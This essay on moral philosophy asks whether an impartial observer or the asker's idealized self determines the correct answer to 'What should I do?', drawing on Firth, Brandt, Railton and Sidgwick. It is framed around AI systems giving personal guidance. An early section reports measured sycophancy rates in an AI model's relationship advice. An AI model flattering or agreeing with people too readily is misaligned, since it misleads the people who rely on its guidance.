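# Impartial observer or idealized self: which standard makes an answer to "What should I do?" correct

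## The question and the two standards

A first-person should-question has the form "Should I do this?" or "What should I do?", and the asker is the person who poses it and whose action it concerns. People have long taken such questions to friends, relatives, priests and doctors, and many now also take them to AI systems. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic of conversations with its AI model Claude, took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered it for unique users to about 639,000, and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. These shares are rough, because an automatic classifier sorted the conversations and Claude's users are not representative of people in general. The study left open what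 good guidance from an AI would be.

Part of that problem is a question much older than AI: what makes an answer to "What should I do?" correct, whoever gives it? Moral philosophy offers two standards that might settle it. Under the impartial-observer standard, an answer is correct if an impartial observer would approve of the asker's acting on it. This observer is an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts and has no stake in, or attachment to, anyone involved. Under the idealized-self standard, an answer is correct if the asker's idealized self would want the asker to act on it. The idealized self is the asker with full information and no errors of reasoning, and with the same concerns unless the information changes them.

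Adam Smith described an impartial spectator in 1759, and Roderick Firth gave the idea its best-known modern definition in 1952. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton largely developed the modern version of the idealized self, and Loeb (1995) placed their accounts among the "enormously popular" theories of what is good for a person. The two standards often agree. Both imply that a walker about to eat a poisonous mushroom by mistake should not eat it. The standards can differ when the asker cares about particular people or projects more than a stranger would, because the idealized self may keep those attachments, which the impartial observer lacks.

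### A standard is not a method

A standard of correctness is what makes an answer right. A method is a way of looking for the answer, and it may be nothing like the standard.

Philosophers have argued over this distinction at length in connection with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Its classical defenders did not offer it as a method for making decisions, and it seems unworkable as one, since nobody can add up all the effects of an act before acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to work through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgment, and Henry Sidgwick held that the end that supplies the criterion of rightness need not be the end people consciously aim at. Similarly, the laws of physics determine where a golf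 ball goes, but a golfer who stopped to calculate forces would play badly. Total return is what makes an investment good, yet the best method may be to buy an index fund and leave it alone.

A standard can imply that people should not use it as a method. If most people who try to calculate well-being make serious mistakes, then by the utilitarian standard most people ought not to try. Derek Parfit calls such a standard self-effacing, which is different from self-refuting. In *Utilitarizam*, Cekić credits Eugene Bales with the original argument for separating standard from method, and believes the idea arose as a possible reply to the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much.

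Opponents object that a standard nobody consults has lost its force. The usual reply is that people still need the standard to choose between methods and improve the ones they have. An investor who never thinks about returns from day to day still needs the idea of return to see why an index fund was a sensible choice. This reply helps, but some tension remains. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, thinks it can be problematic to prescribe a method dominated by rules and then deny rules any part in what makes acts right. A person could follow the recommended rules faithfully and still do wrong by the standard.

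Someone who builds an AI to give correct answers needs a clearer idea of the standard than a person needs to get through life, because building it involves marking some answers as better than others. Anthropic's work on relationship advice is an example. The researchers had Claude write two responses to each of many invented situations, and a separate copy of Claude graded how closely each response followed the company's written account of how Claude should behave. They also measured sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with people or praising them too readily. They found it in 9% of all guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. On relationship guidance, the newer model Opus 4.7 had half its predecessor's rate.

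Frankness is worth having, but an AI can say "leave the job" and "keep the job" equally frankly. If the person must do one or the other and the two are not equally good for them, at most one answer is correct. A low sycophancy rate shows that the adviser is willing to disagree, but neither that nor a high rate of satisfied users shows whether the adviser is right.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two methods. In one, the AI questions the asker at length about what they care about and reasons from there. In the other, the AI strips the names from the story, works out how each option affects everyone in it, and reasons from that. Both run well, but they give the same asker opposite advice. Refining either method will not show which advice was correct. The developer needs a standard for that. The first method leans toward the idealized self, and the second toward the impartial observer.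 This doesn't mean the AI must apply the standard itself in every conversation, but the developer can't choose or test methods without one.

The same imagined judge can play two different roles, which is one source of confusion. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* distinguishes the view that the responses of a suitably placed judge *constitute* what is morally right from the view that they are only *evidence* of it. On the evidence view, the judge is like a thermometer, which measures a temperature that doesn't depend on it. So an adviser who suggests "imagine how this would look to someone with no stake in it" has not yet shown which standard they accept. They may think the asker's idealized self has the final word and be suggesting the exercise only to help the asker calm down.

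Both standards also assume full information, which no actual adviser has, so a reasonable answer may not be the correct one. The encyclopedia's discussion of consequentialism includes the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Some utilitarians say that Alice acted wrongly but deserves no blame. Others judge the act by what she could have foreseen and say she did nothing wrong. An adviser who had told Alice to buy the ticket would be in the same position. Under standards that assume full information, it is natural to call that advice reasonable but incorrect, and a fair assessment of any adviser, human or AI, has to include both judgments.

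### Prudential, moral, agent-relative, partial

Each standard comes from a theory about only part of "What should I do?" Ben-Moshe, following Smith, uses the impartial spectator to say when *moral* judgments are correct. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, introduced the idealized self to say what is *non-morally* good for a person. Each standard may therefore suit a different kind of question, and to test this we need names for the kinds.

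A prudential question is about what would be good for the asker. Someone who asks "Should I have this tooth out now or wait?" is weighing discomfort this week against pain next year, both in their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* draws a contrast from personal experience: a trip to the dentist feels like that sort of weighing, while giving blood feels like a small sacrifice. Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person (pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of things such as friendship and knowledge), but whichever view is right, a prudential question concerns how the asker's own life goes.

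A moral question is about what is right or wrong, given everyone affected. "Should I tell the buyer that the brakes on my car are worn?" is a moral question because the buyer's safety counts as well as the seller's price. A moral question can have a different answer from a question about what is good for the person acting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but whether it was good for the donor is still an open question.

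An agent-relative reason is a reason whose full statement refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the idea with a phone call. Suppose there is reason for me to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. That reason could fall under either of two principles, each meant to hold for every person *p* and every action *A*:

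- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

If the principle is about "someone", the friendship is incidental and the reason is agent-neutral. I would have had just as strong a reason to make a call that cheered a stranger as much. If the principle is about "*p*'s friend", the letter *p* appears in the condition and the reason is agent-relative. I have it because she is *my* friend. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction by looking for that letter in the general principle. Philip Pettit instead asked whether the full statement of the reason needs a word such as "his" or "my" that refers back to the person who has it. The definition used here is close to Pettit's. Other people can have agent-relative reasons to phone her too. Her brother has one because she is his sister.

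Partiality is giving some people more weight because of one's relationship to them. Someone who spends Saturday helping a friend move house, when a stranger needs the help more, is partial to the friend. Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Most people would think that helping the friend is permissible but perhaps not required, and that a parent who gave his own child no more attention than any other child would be failing in a duty.

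The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, if what they do in that respect is not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. A professor on a hiring committee can be impartial between the candidates and impartial between her own children, but partial to her children over other people's. The impartial observer in the standard is impartial toward everyone the act affects, including the person asking what to do.

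These four terms overlap. Pettit's examples of agent-relative reasons include "it is in his interest", so prudential reasons are agent-relative too. A promise to a stranger gives the person who made it an agent-relative reason to keep it, but that reason involves no partiality. A daughter's reason to visit her mother in hospital may be moral, agent-relative and partial in its effect all at once.

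### A post abroad, a relief post, or home

In one example, the asker is the eldest child of ageing parents who need regular help, and the siblings cannot manage alone. An employer offers the asker a post abroad that would greatly improve the asker's life. A relief organisation then offers a different post, just as far away, which would be hard on the asker but do great good for strangers. The asker can take one of the two posts or stay at home, and asks, "What should I do?"

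The family side of the case is common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes a grown child who must decide how much happiness, financial security and spare-bedroom space to give up for a parent who needs care, often when a partner and children have claims too. It adds that philosophers were late to take up the problem.

Sartre (1946) gave a well-known earlier example of the choice between a parent at home and a larger cause elsewhere. In *Existentialism is a Humanism*, he told of a student whose brother had died in 1940 and whose father had gone off as a collaborator. The student could stay with his mother, who had no other consolation, or leave to fight with the Free French. Staying would certainly help her, while leaving would serve a far larger cause but might make no difference. Sartre thought that neither Christian doctrine nor Kant could decide the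 matter for him, and that people who choose an adviser already know, more or less, what advice they will get. Similarly, choosing a standard goes some way toward choosing the answer. When the adviser is an AI, its makers may have chosen the standard before anyone asks it a question.

The table gives each option's gains and losses compared with staying.

| Option | Asker | Parents | Siblings | Strangers |
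|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post abroad | +10 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| Relief post | −4 | −8 | −3 | +20 |

The numbers are made up for illustration. Each stands for how much better or worse life would go for that person or group, taken as a whole, than if the asker stayed. Staying is the baseline, so its row is all zeros, even though the asker may already be tired and short of money. The table also assumes that one scale can measure gains and losses to different people. That is a large assumption, but it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

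Only the asker's column matters if "What should I do?" is a prudential question, but all four matter if it is a moral one. "They are my parents" is an agent-relative reason, and a colleague with the same two offers but no such parents would not have it. An asker is being partial if they treat a loss of 8 to their parents as worse than a loss of 8 to strangers because the parents are their own. The table does not include that extra weight or how much the asker cares about the relief work.

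## The impartial observer as the standard

An impartial observer looking at those three options would have no parents among the people affected and no career at stake. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith thought that moral judgment requires something like this position.

Hume began from the way people talk. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls the same person depraved, he expects his listeners to agree, so he has to leave his private situation and take up a point of view he shares with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Rasputin as an example. I can agree that he is your enemy without thinking him mine, but if I agree that he is depraved, I condemn him too. Hume also saw a practical need for a common point of view. Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Hume thought people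 feel the pain of distant people less than the pain of people nearby, so they would continually contradict each other if each judged only from their own position. Hume's point of view doesn't demand much impartiality, though, because an elitist who thinks the powerful have rights other people lack might sincerely expect every sound judge to agree.

Smith's spectator is more demanding. Smith used "sympathy" to mean imagining oneself in another person's situation and coming to share their feeling. We approve of the feeling if we fully share it and disapprove if we don't. Ben-Moshe describes how the spectator develops from sympathy. People learn to judge themselves by watching how others react to them, discover that those others are often ill-informed or self-interested, and so imagine a bystander who is neither. A man furious over a small slight can ask whether such a bystander, knowing the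 whole story, could share his anger. If not, the anger is out of proportion. Where interests conflict, Smith wanted people to look at both sides "with the eyes of a third person" who has no connection with either.

A bystander imagined by slaveholders might consider only slaveholders' interests. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes the spectator of a particular society from a universal spectator, who considers everyone the act affects. Only the universal spectator is impartial in the sense the standard requires.

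### Firth's definition

Firth (1951, dated 1952 by most later writers), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, used the imagined judge to define "right". On his analysis, to say that an act *x* is right is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. An act can therefore be right even if no ideal observer exists, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The reaction has to be a feeling or attitude such as approval. It can't be the belief that *x* is right, because the definition would then be circular. Since the definition covers "any" ideal observer, a single one who reacted differently would make the claim that *x* is right false.

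Firth found the observer's six traits by looking at what people already want in a moral judge and taking each quality to its limit. He accepted that the result would be "a partial description of God".

The observer is **omniscient about non-ethical facts**, knowing everything that would happen under each option and what everyone involved believes and feels. Ethical facts are excluded because the observer's reactions are supposed to settle them. The observer needs all this knowledge even to judge one person's choice of job. According to Jaśtal's *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu* (2007), Firth thought that no weaker condition could guarantee that the observer had taken every relevant fact into account.

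The observer is also **omnipercipient**, meaning that it imagines all these facts vividly. Someone can know that a parent is lonely but have little idea what her evenings are like. Firth pointed out that people sometimes disqualify themselves as judges because they can't picture the facts well enough. He also cited moralists who blame many crimes on a lack of imagination, and others who think it largely explains why people treat strangers worse than siblings.

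**Disinterested.** Firth's definition uses the idea of an essentially particular property, which is one that nobody can define without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". Being a nurse is a general property, and being Anna's nurse is an essentially particular one. A person has a particular interest in something if three conditions hold:

- They want it.
- They believe that it has some essentially particular property.
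- They would want it less, or not at all, without that belief.

Suppose a man wants a hospital bed to go to a certain patient because she is *his* mother, and would want this less if he learned that she was not. This is a particular interest, and a disinterested observer has no particular interests. If he wants her to have the bed because she is the sickest person waiting, the observer can want the same thing.

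The observer is also **dispassionate**, which limits its emotions as disinterestedness limits its desires. Jaśtal takes Firth to exclude jealousy, self-love, personal hatred and other emotions aimed at particular individuals as such. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, the observer is incapable of any emotion. Jaśtal's narrower reading fits better with a theory that otherwise gives the observer a normal human psychology. Firth used disinterestedness and dispassion together to explain impartiality, which is hard to define without moral language. John Stuart Mill, for instance, described impartiality as being influenced only by the considerations that *ought* to influence the case, but Firth could not use that definition because it contains "ought".

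The observer is **consistent**, judging the same act the same way whenever the facts are the same. People distrust a judge who excuses an act on Monday and condemns it on the same facts on Tuesday, even if the judge is well informed and has nothing to gain.

**Otherwise normal.** In every other respect the observer is a normal human being. Perfect knowledge and freedom from bias do not by themselves produce approval of anything, so Firth relied on ordinary human psychology to explain the observer's reactions. This is the least precise of the six traits. Normal people differ in how much they fear pain and death, for example, and Jaśtal doubts that anyone could choose the right amount of fear for the observer without making a moral decision. Firth thought such differences would need no separate attention once the observer's knowledge, imagination and impartiality were specified.

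### Taking "I" out of the question

Firth called his theory absolutist because its analysis of moral terms contains no words such as "I", "my" or "now", whose reference depends on who is speaking and when. He didn't mean that moral rules have no exceptions. Suppose instead that "staying is right" meant "I approve of staying". If the asker with the two job offers said that staying is right and a brother said that it is wrong, each would be describing their own attitude, and both statements could be true. On Firth's analysis, both are talking about how any ideal observer would react, so they can't both be right.

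The observer therefore can't judge "Should I take the relief post?" as it stands. Firth analyzes moral statements, but his analysis also shows how to restate the asker's question.

1. Replace "I" with a general description. A name won't do, because being that named person is an essentially particular property. The "I" becomes "an eldest child whose ageing parents need regular help, whose siblings cannot manage alone, and who has offers of two distant posts".
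2. Replace "my parents" with "that person's parents". The observer still knows that these people are the parents of the person who must choose, because parenthood is a general relation. The fact that they are *mine* drops out.
3. Replace moral words with facts. "Abandoning them" becomes an account of who would do the shopping, how often the eldest child could fly home, and how much worse the parents' lives would be.
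4. Replace "should" with the observer's reaction: "Would any ideal observer approve of this person's taking the relief post, and disapprove of the alternatives?" If every observer would approve of two of the options, either is permissible.
5. Apply the answer. The asker has to recognise "I am the person in that description", which is the one point at which "I" comes back.

The answer can still depend on who is asking, as long as a general description can include the relevant difference. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) considers a version on which an action is right "for an agent in a given set of circumstances". Leaving might be right for someone whose siblings could cope and wrong for this asker. Henry Sidgwick had made the similar point that if an act is right for me and wrong for you, our cases must differ in some way besides our being different people.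 The description still includes the family relationship, so the observer can take it into account, though this does not settle whether he would approve of loyalty to parents.

### Brandt's criticism and his own version

Richard Brandt thought well of Firth's theory and listed seven merits in a 1955 paper, which Kawall quotes. One is that moral opinions can be correct or incorrect even though sympathy has a proper part in forming them. Another is that the theory explains why people facing a moral decision value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent.

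Brandt objected that omniscience conflicts with being otherwise normal. Someone who knows everything can't be surprised, disappointed or anxious, and a being whose emotional life is that strange might not react to anything as a human would. He proposed that the observer should know only the relevant facts, meaning those whose absence from his knowledge could change his reaction. Firth replied that this brings in a second, omniscient observer to say what the first one needs to know. He added that an observer with incomplete knowledge might also have false beliefs that distort his reactions. The reply about a second observer seems stronger against a method for finding the correct answer than against a standard for what makes it correct, because learning a fact can change someone's reaction even if nobody is able to say beforehand that it would.

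Brandt also doubted that all ideal observers would agree. He cited anthropological and psychological research which, he thought, showed that people from different cultures can react differently to the same act even when they have the same information and no personal stake. Suppose one ideal observer would approve of the asker's leaving and another would disapprove. Firth's analysis makes an act right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every one would disapprove, so leaving would be neither. Firth answered that no such research can rule out ignorance, self-interest and failure to understand other people as causes of the disagreement. Jaśtal concludes that no test can settle the dispute, because everyone extrapolates their picture of the ideal observer from their own reactions. If Jaśtal is right, Firth could reasonably hope that the observers would agree, but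 he hadn't shown that they would. Brandt defended a relativist version of the theory.

In his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, Brandt called his version the Qualified Attitude Method. According to Ben-Moshe, he used it mainly to provide a standard of correctness for moral judgments, whereas Firth wanted to analyse what moral words mean. Brandt's aim is easier to defend, because many people ask "What should I do?" without thinking of an imaginary observer, which makes it doubtful that their words refer to one. The impartial-observer standard requires only that an observer's attitudes determine which answer is correct, and they could do so even if people's words don't refer to an observer.

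### Love, compassion and the benevolent observer

Firth deliberately left love and compassion off his list. He did not think these virtues necessarily made someone "a better moral judge, however superior as a person". He thought they help a judge because they are closely connected with knowledge and disinterestedness, which the observer already has. Smith's spectator isn't benevolent by definition either. He approves of kindness because he can imagine being the person who receives it. Mill, however, wrote of a "disinterested and benevolent spectator", and Campbell notes that the philosopher R. M. Hare wrongly credited Firth with a benevolent observer.

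Campbell defends an impartial observer standard. His observer knows all the relevant facts, is rational, and cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. Otherwise the observer has the simplest psychology that these traits allow. Because of this last condition, the observer cares about promises only so far as they affect someone's welfare, whereas a normal person may dislike a broken promise even when it harms nobody. On this view, welfare is therefore the only thing with moral value in itself, which makes the theory an unusual form of utilitarianism.

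Impartial observers can reach different verdicts on the asker's three options. With the made-up numbers, the post abroad changes total welfare by 10 − 8 − 3 = −1 relative to staying, and the relief post changes it by −4 − 8 − 3 + 20 = +5. A benevolent observer who ranks options by total welfare would put the relief post first, staying second and the post abroad last. Firth's observer knows and imagines the same gains and losses but need not add them up. As an otherwise normal human being, he might disapprove of leaving dependent parents even if leaving raised total welfare, and the six traits don't settle whether he would.

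Campbell's theory gives more definite answers, but some of them are hard to accept. It implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that however large and happy a population is, a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Campbell accepts this, and he also proposes that people give up words such as "ought" and "duty" and talk only about what is better or worse. If someone asked his observer "What should I do?", the observer would rank the options but wouldn't tell them to take the best one.

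### The case for the observer on first-person questions

The standard's main attraction is that it rules out special pleading. An asker who thinks that eldest children in general should stay, but claims an exception, has to find some general feature that makes this case different, such as the parents having urged the asker to go. "Because it's me" isn't such a feature, and it disappears when the question is restated.

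Jonathan Harrison, an early commentator on Firth, objected that this assumes something the observer is supposed to decide. It is a moral question whether the observer must treat two cases alike when they differ only in which individuals are involved, and on Firth's theory only the observer's reactions could answer it. This is a serious problem for Firth's project of defining moral words in non-moral terms. It matters less for someone who only wants a standard and already believes that "because it's me" is no excuse.

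Another advantage is that both sides of a dispute get the same answer. If a woman asks "Should I stay?" and her brother asks "Should my sister stay?", the standard restates both as the same question. An adviser could not correctly tell her to go and tell him that she should stay. This supports the argument in *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) that Firth's theory can explain genuine moral disagreement, which is difficult for theories that tie moral statements to each speaker's own state of mind.

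The strongest argument for the impartial observer is that it takes into account people who are not part of the conversation. An adviser usually hears from one person, who may leave others out of the story or not care about them. If a seller asks whether to mention a car's worn brakes, the buyer isn't there to object. The observer knows about the danger to the buyer and imagines it vividly, whatever the seller says. An answer that ignored the buyer could therefore be incorrect even if the seller had no conscience and never regretted following it.

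These arguments carry less weight when someone is deciding whether to have a tooth out now or wait, since hardly anyone else is affected.

Critics also doubt that anyone could know what such an observer would think. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, writing about Hume, argued that people can't even begin to anticipate the reactions of a judge who knows every subtle, long-term effect. Kawall answers that predicting a reaction doesn't require sharing the perspective behind it. People can learn how bats react without having echolocation, and they can be confident that an ideal observer would react badly to torture. This is convincing for clear cases, but the observer's reaction to the two job offers is harder to predict, because it depends a good deal on how the parents' health will change and how much the relief work will achieve.

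### The charge of indifference

Many critics, including Brandt in his later work and the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, find Firth's observer too cold to be a good judge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents the objection, someone with no emotional responses and no particular interests sounds deeply indifferent, and such a person's reactions could not plausibly define morality. For example, a judge who has never been attached to anyone might not understand what it means to leave an ageing parent.

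On the narrower reading of "dispassionate", the objection is partly wrong about the observer. He can't favour a woman because she is *his* mother, but he can be distressed that an old woman is lonely, and he imagines her loneliness more vividly than her own children do. Jaśtal raises the opposite worry, that such an observer would feel too much. If he shared the parents' fear, the asker's exhaustion and the strangers' need, all at full strength, he might have no stable reaction of his own. If "dispassionate" means having no emotions at all, the objection is much harder to answer.

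Defenders could also add compassion to the list of traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that such additions can make the theory circular. If a "wise" observer is simply one who judges correctly, we learn nothing from being told that the correct answer is the wise observer's answer. Compassion is safer than wisdom here, because Campbell can describe his observer's benevolence as care for welfare without using a moral word. But his observer also shows that adding compassion can change the verdicts.

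Smith's spectator avoids much of the problem because he judges by sharing people's feelings. Rankin's *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) likewise argues that the ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, partly because passion provides a motive to act.

Even a warmer observer has no attachment to the asker or the asker's parents. The asker might believe that such an observer would approve of taking the relief post, and even that taking it would be morally best, but still wonder why this should decide what to do. Ben-Moshe raises a version of this worry against Firth, arguing that if the observer is so far removed from human sensibilities, it is unclear why his decisions should bind or motivate us.

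## The idealized self as the standard

That doubt is harder to raise if the judge is a better-informed version of the asker. People's wants often change as they learn more, and the change usually looks like an improvement. Loeb imagines wanting to give up philosophy to become a lifeguard, then losing much of the desire on learning that lifeguards earn even less. He already cares about money, so learning this fact is enough to weaken the desire. The idealized-self standard extends this kind of correction to every fact that could change what the asker wants.

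### Sidgwick and the contented pig

Henry Sidgwick set out an early version of this standard in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), where he tried to explain what a man's "good on the whole" is. He argued that it can't be whatever the man wants now, because he may be wrong about what it will bring, or whatever will content him later, because some ways of living change what a person wants. If a gifted young man takes to drink and ends up perfectly satisfied, Sidgwick thought we would count his satisfaction as part of the damage, since he has lived "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something more.

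To avoid this result, Sidgwick placed the informed desire in the present. He held that a man's future good on the whole is what he would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. The preference that counts is that of the young man who compares both lives before he has started drinking, not that of the older man whom drink has changed.

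Sidgwick doubted that people commonly mean anything as elaborate as this account when they talk of someone's good. He also thought the account left something out, because it describes what a man would want but includes no claim that he ought to seek it.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt, who had earlier defended a version of the impartial observer, turned to individual desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed to replace talk of what is "good" with talk of what a person "rationally desires", because psychologists could in principle test whether a desire is rational. He called the test cognitive psychotherapy and defined it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", vividly and at an appropriate time (quoted in Sennett, *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*). A desire is rational if it would survive this process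 and irrational otherwise. The relevant information comes from the science of the person's own day, publicly accessible evidence and logic (Velleman 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*).

Suppose a woman asks, "Should I take the teaching job?" She would like the work, but she has hated speaking in front of people since she was nine, when a teacher mocked her. Brandt's test covers aversions as well as desires, so she can apply it to this one.

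She begins by separating the aversion from its expected consequences. If she dislikes speaking only because she thinks she will do it badly and lose the job, evidence about how well she speaks can correct her. Brandt is interested in the aversion that remains when she ignores the consequences, which in her case is a dread of standing up in front of a class at all. She then collects the facts that bear on it. The dread began with one teacher, who mocked her and several other children. Her pupils will mostly be thinking about other things. She talks happily to eight people over dinner.

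She calls these facts to mind in detail when she is alert, has no doubt that they are true, and feels the dread, such as when a colleague invites her to give a talk. She repeats this over many weeks, because a feeling that began in childhood rarely goes away the first time a person hears the facts. During this time, nobody may call her fear silly, reward her for losing it, use their prestige to sway her or put her into an artificially relaxed state. Brandt excludes these influences because they could change the feeling without facts or logic.

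If the dread would fade, it is irrational and shouldn't count against the job. If it would survive, it is rational, which for Brandt means only that it isn't irrational. The standard applies even if she never goes through the process, because it depends on what would happen to the dread if she did. Another woman with the same history, considering the same facts, might keep her dread, so the correct answer for her could be different.

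By Brandt's definition, whether a desire is rational depends heavily on how stubborn it is. Sennett objects that an alcoholic may keep craving drink after losing his family and job, however vividly he pictures the facts, and that his craving then counts as rational. Brandt accepted such cases. He wrote that some desires resist this process because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that they count as rational by his definition.

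Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, raises the opposite difficulty, that awareness of the facts can also remove a desire that has nothing wrong with it. A man who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he repeatedly and vividly pictured where tripe comes from. Someone might no longer want to spend their life with a partner if they knew every thought the partner has ever had. Hubin sees no reason to give up either the dinner or the partner. He contrasts these cases with that of a friend who wants shares in a company whose stock is about to crash. She *should* lose her desire when she learns the facts, because she wanted the shares only to make money, whereas the tripe lover *would* lose his only because he is squeamish.

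### Railton's A and A+

Railton starts with an actual person, A, and describes an idealized version, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature that apply to them. A+ also has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and never errs in choosing means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want or seek if A+ were in A's actual condition. Roughly, something is good for A if it would satisfy the wants that A+ would choose for A.

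The standard can't be what A+ wants for himself, because A and A+ have different needs. A may badly need a map, a doctor's opinion or a second look at a contract, while A+ has no use for any of them.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched. His stomach is upset, he is homesick, and he craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, because travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. He also knows that plenty of clear liquid would quickly help Lonnie and even ease the homesickness, and he takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find it. If he were in Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear liquids rather than milk. The correct answer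 to Lonnie's question "Should I have the milk?" is therefore no, even though he craves it and his choice affects hardly anyone else.

Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his dehydration, his digestion, his tastes and his ability to acquire new tastes. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to want clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus's reaction therefore indicates which facts make the answer correct, but the reaction doesn't make it correct.

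In the story Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he sees a sign for 7-Up, drinks two lukewarm bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and starts to recover. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without learning why they help. Another traveller, Tad, wants clear liquids from the start and perks up while Lonnie is still listless. Railton thinks this kind of trial and error is common, and he predicts from it that, other things equal, people judge their own interests better than outsiders do. But he adds that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests, so an adviser can be right about something the asker has never considered.

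Railton's question also gives better answers in the cases that are difficult for Brandt. A+ might no longer want to eat tripe but still want A, who will never think about where it comes from, to enjoy eating it. An alcoholic's A+ might crave alcohol as strongly as ever but want A to be free of the craving.

### What the idealization changes and what it keeps

The three accounts improve the asker in similar ways, though not to the same degree.

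| | Sidgwick | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Every consequence of every available course | What current science and public evidence support | All facts about the person and the circumstances, and the laws that apply |
| Imagination | Enough to realise each consequence fully | Ideally vivid, and repeated | Unlimited |
| Reasoning | Accurate foresight | Guided by logic | Perfect in fitting means to ends |
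| Question | What would you want now? | Would this desire survive? | What would you want yourself to want in your actual situation? |

None of them makes the asker kinder, braver or more impartial, except to the extent that information has that effect. Lonnie-Plus has Lonnie's constitution and history. Like Firth's observer, he knows all the facts and imagines them vividly, but unlike the observer, who has no particular attachments, he has whatever attachments Lonnie has.

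Philosophers disagree about whether A+ must also keep A's ultimate ends, the things A wants for their own sake. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) argues that full information and good instrumental reasoning should change only how A pursues those ends. A reader replied that learning so many new facts might change the ends as well. The response to that reader reports that Railton said much the same when asked, but does not accept the point. Suppose human psychology were such that learning every fact about snails produced an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. It would be strange to conclude that counting grass is good for people.

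The definition of the idealized self used here lets information change a person's concerns, so it faces the snail problem too. The reader who raised the possibility replied that there is little reason to think human psychology works that way, and that A+ would know how the odd desire arose and might well have other desires that opposed it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on what people happen to be like.

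The same post contains a counterexample to the wording of Railton's question. Suppose A's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was, and A+ shares this desire. Becoming A would make A+ much less intelligent, so he would want to die if he were in A's position, even though A has lost no intelligence. The author suggests asking A+ to suppose that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. That seems to solve the problem without changing the idea behind the account.

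### Why the asker might accept the answer

The best argument for this standard is that its answers matter to the person who asked. Railton considers someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is really good for them, usually because they suspect that they know too little or haven't thought clearly. If they learned that, with full information, they would still want their actual self to want it, the worry would lose much of its force. If they learned the opposite, they would presumably feel that this counted against going ahead. Railton treats this as a fact about human psychology and doesn't claim that logic requires it. In "Facts and Values", another 1986 paper, he wrote that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good might fail to engage them in any way. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* likewise says that the goals by which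 we judge a person's life must not be "completely alien" to that person's own.

Sarch (2010) rejects the view that something can be good for a person only if they are capable of caring about it, and argues that none of the philosopher Connie Rosati's five arguments for that view succeeds. If Sarch is right, an answer about what is good for someone could be correct even if they are incapable of caring about it.

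The standard also allows for differences between people. Railton expects people to share interests only so far as they and their situations are alike. A student who takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy may find that philosophy suits him better, and that tells his classmates little about themselves. The choice between staying with ageing parents, a post abroad and a relief post can be used in the same way. Suppose three people face it, and each of them, fully informed, would count a gain or loss to themselves at full value and one to their siblings at half. They differ in how much they care about their parents and about strangers. With the made-up numbers from before, and staying at zero, the sums are:

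| Weight on parents | Weight on strangers | Post abroad | Relief post | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 10 − 12 − 1.5 = −3.5 | −4 − 12 − 1.5 + 2 = −15.5 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 − 4 − 1.5 = 4.5 | −4 − 4 − 1.5 + 2 = −7.5 | Post abroad |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 − 4 − 1.5 = 4.5 | −4 − 4 − 1.5 + 20 = 10.5 | Relief post |

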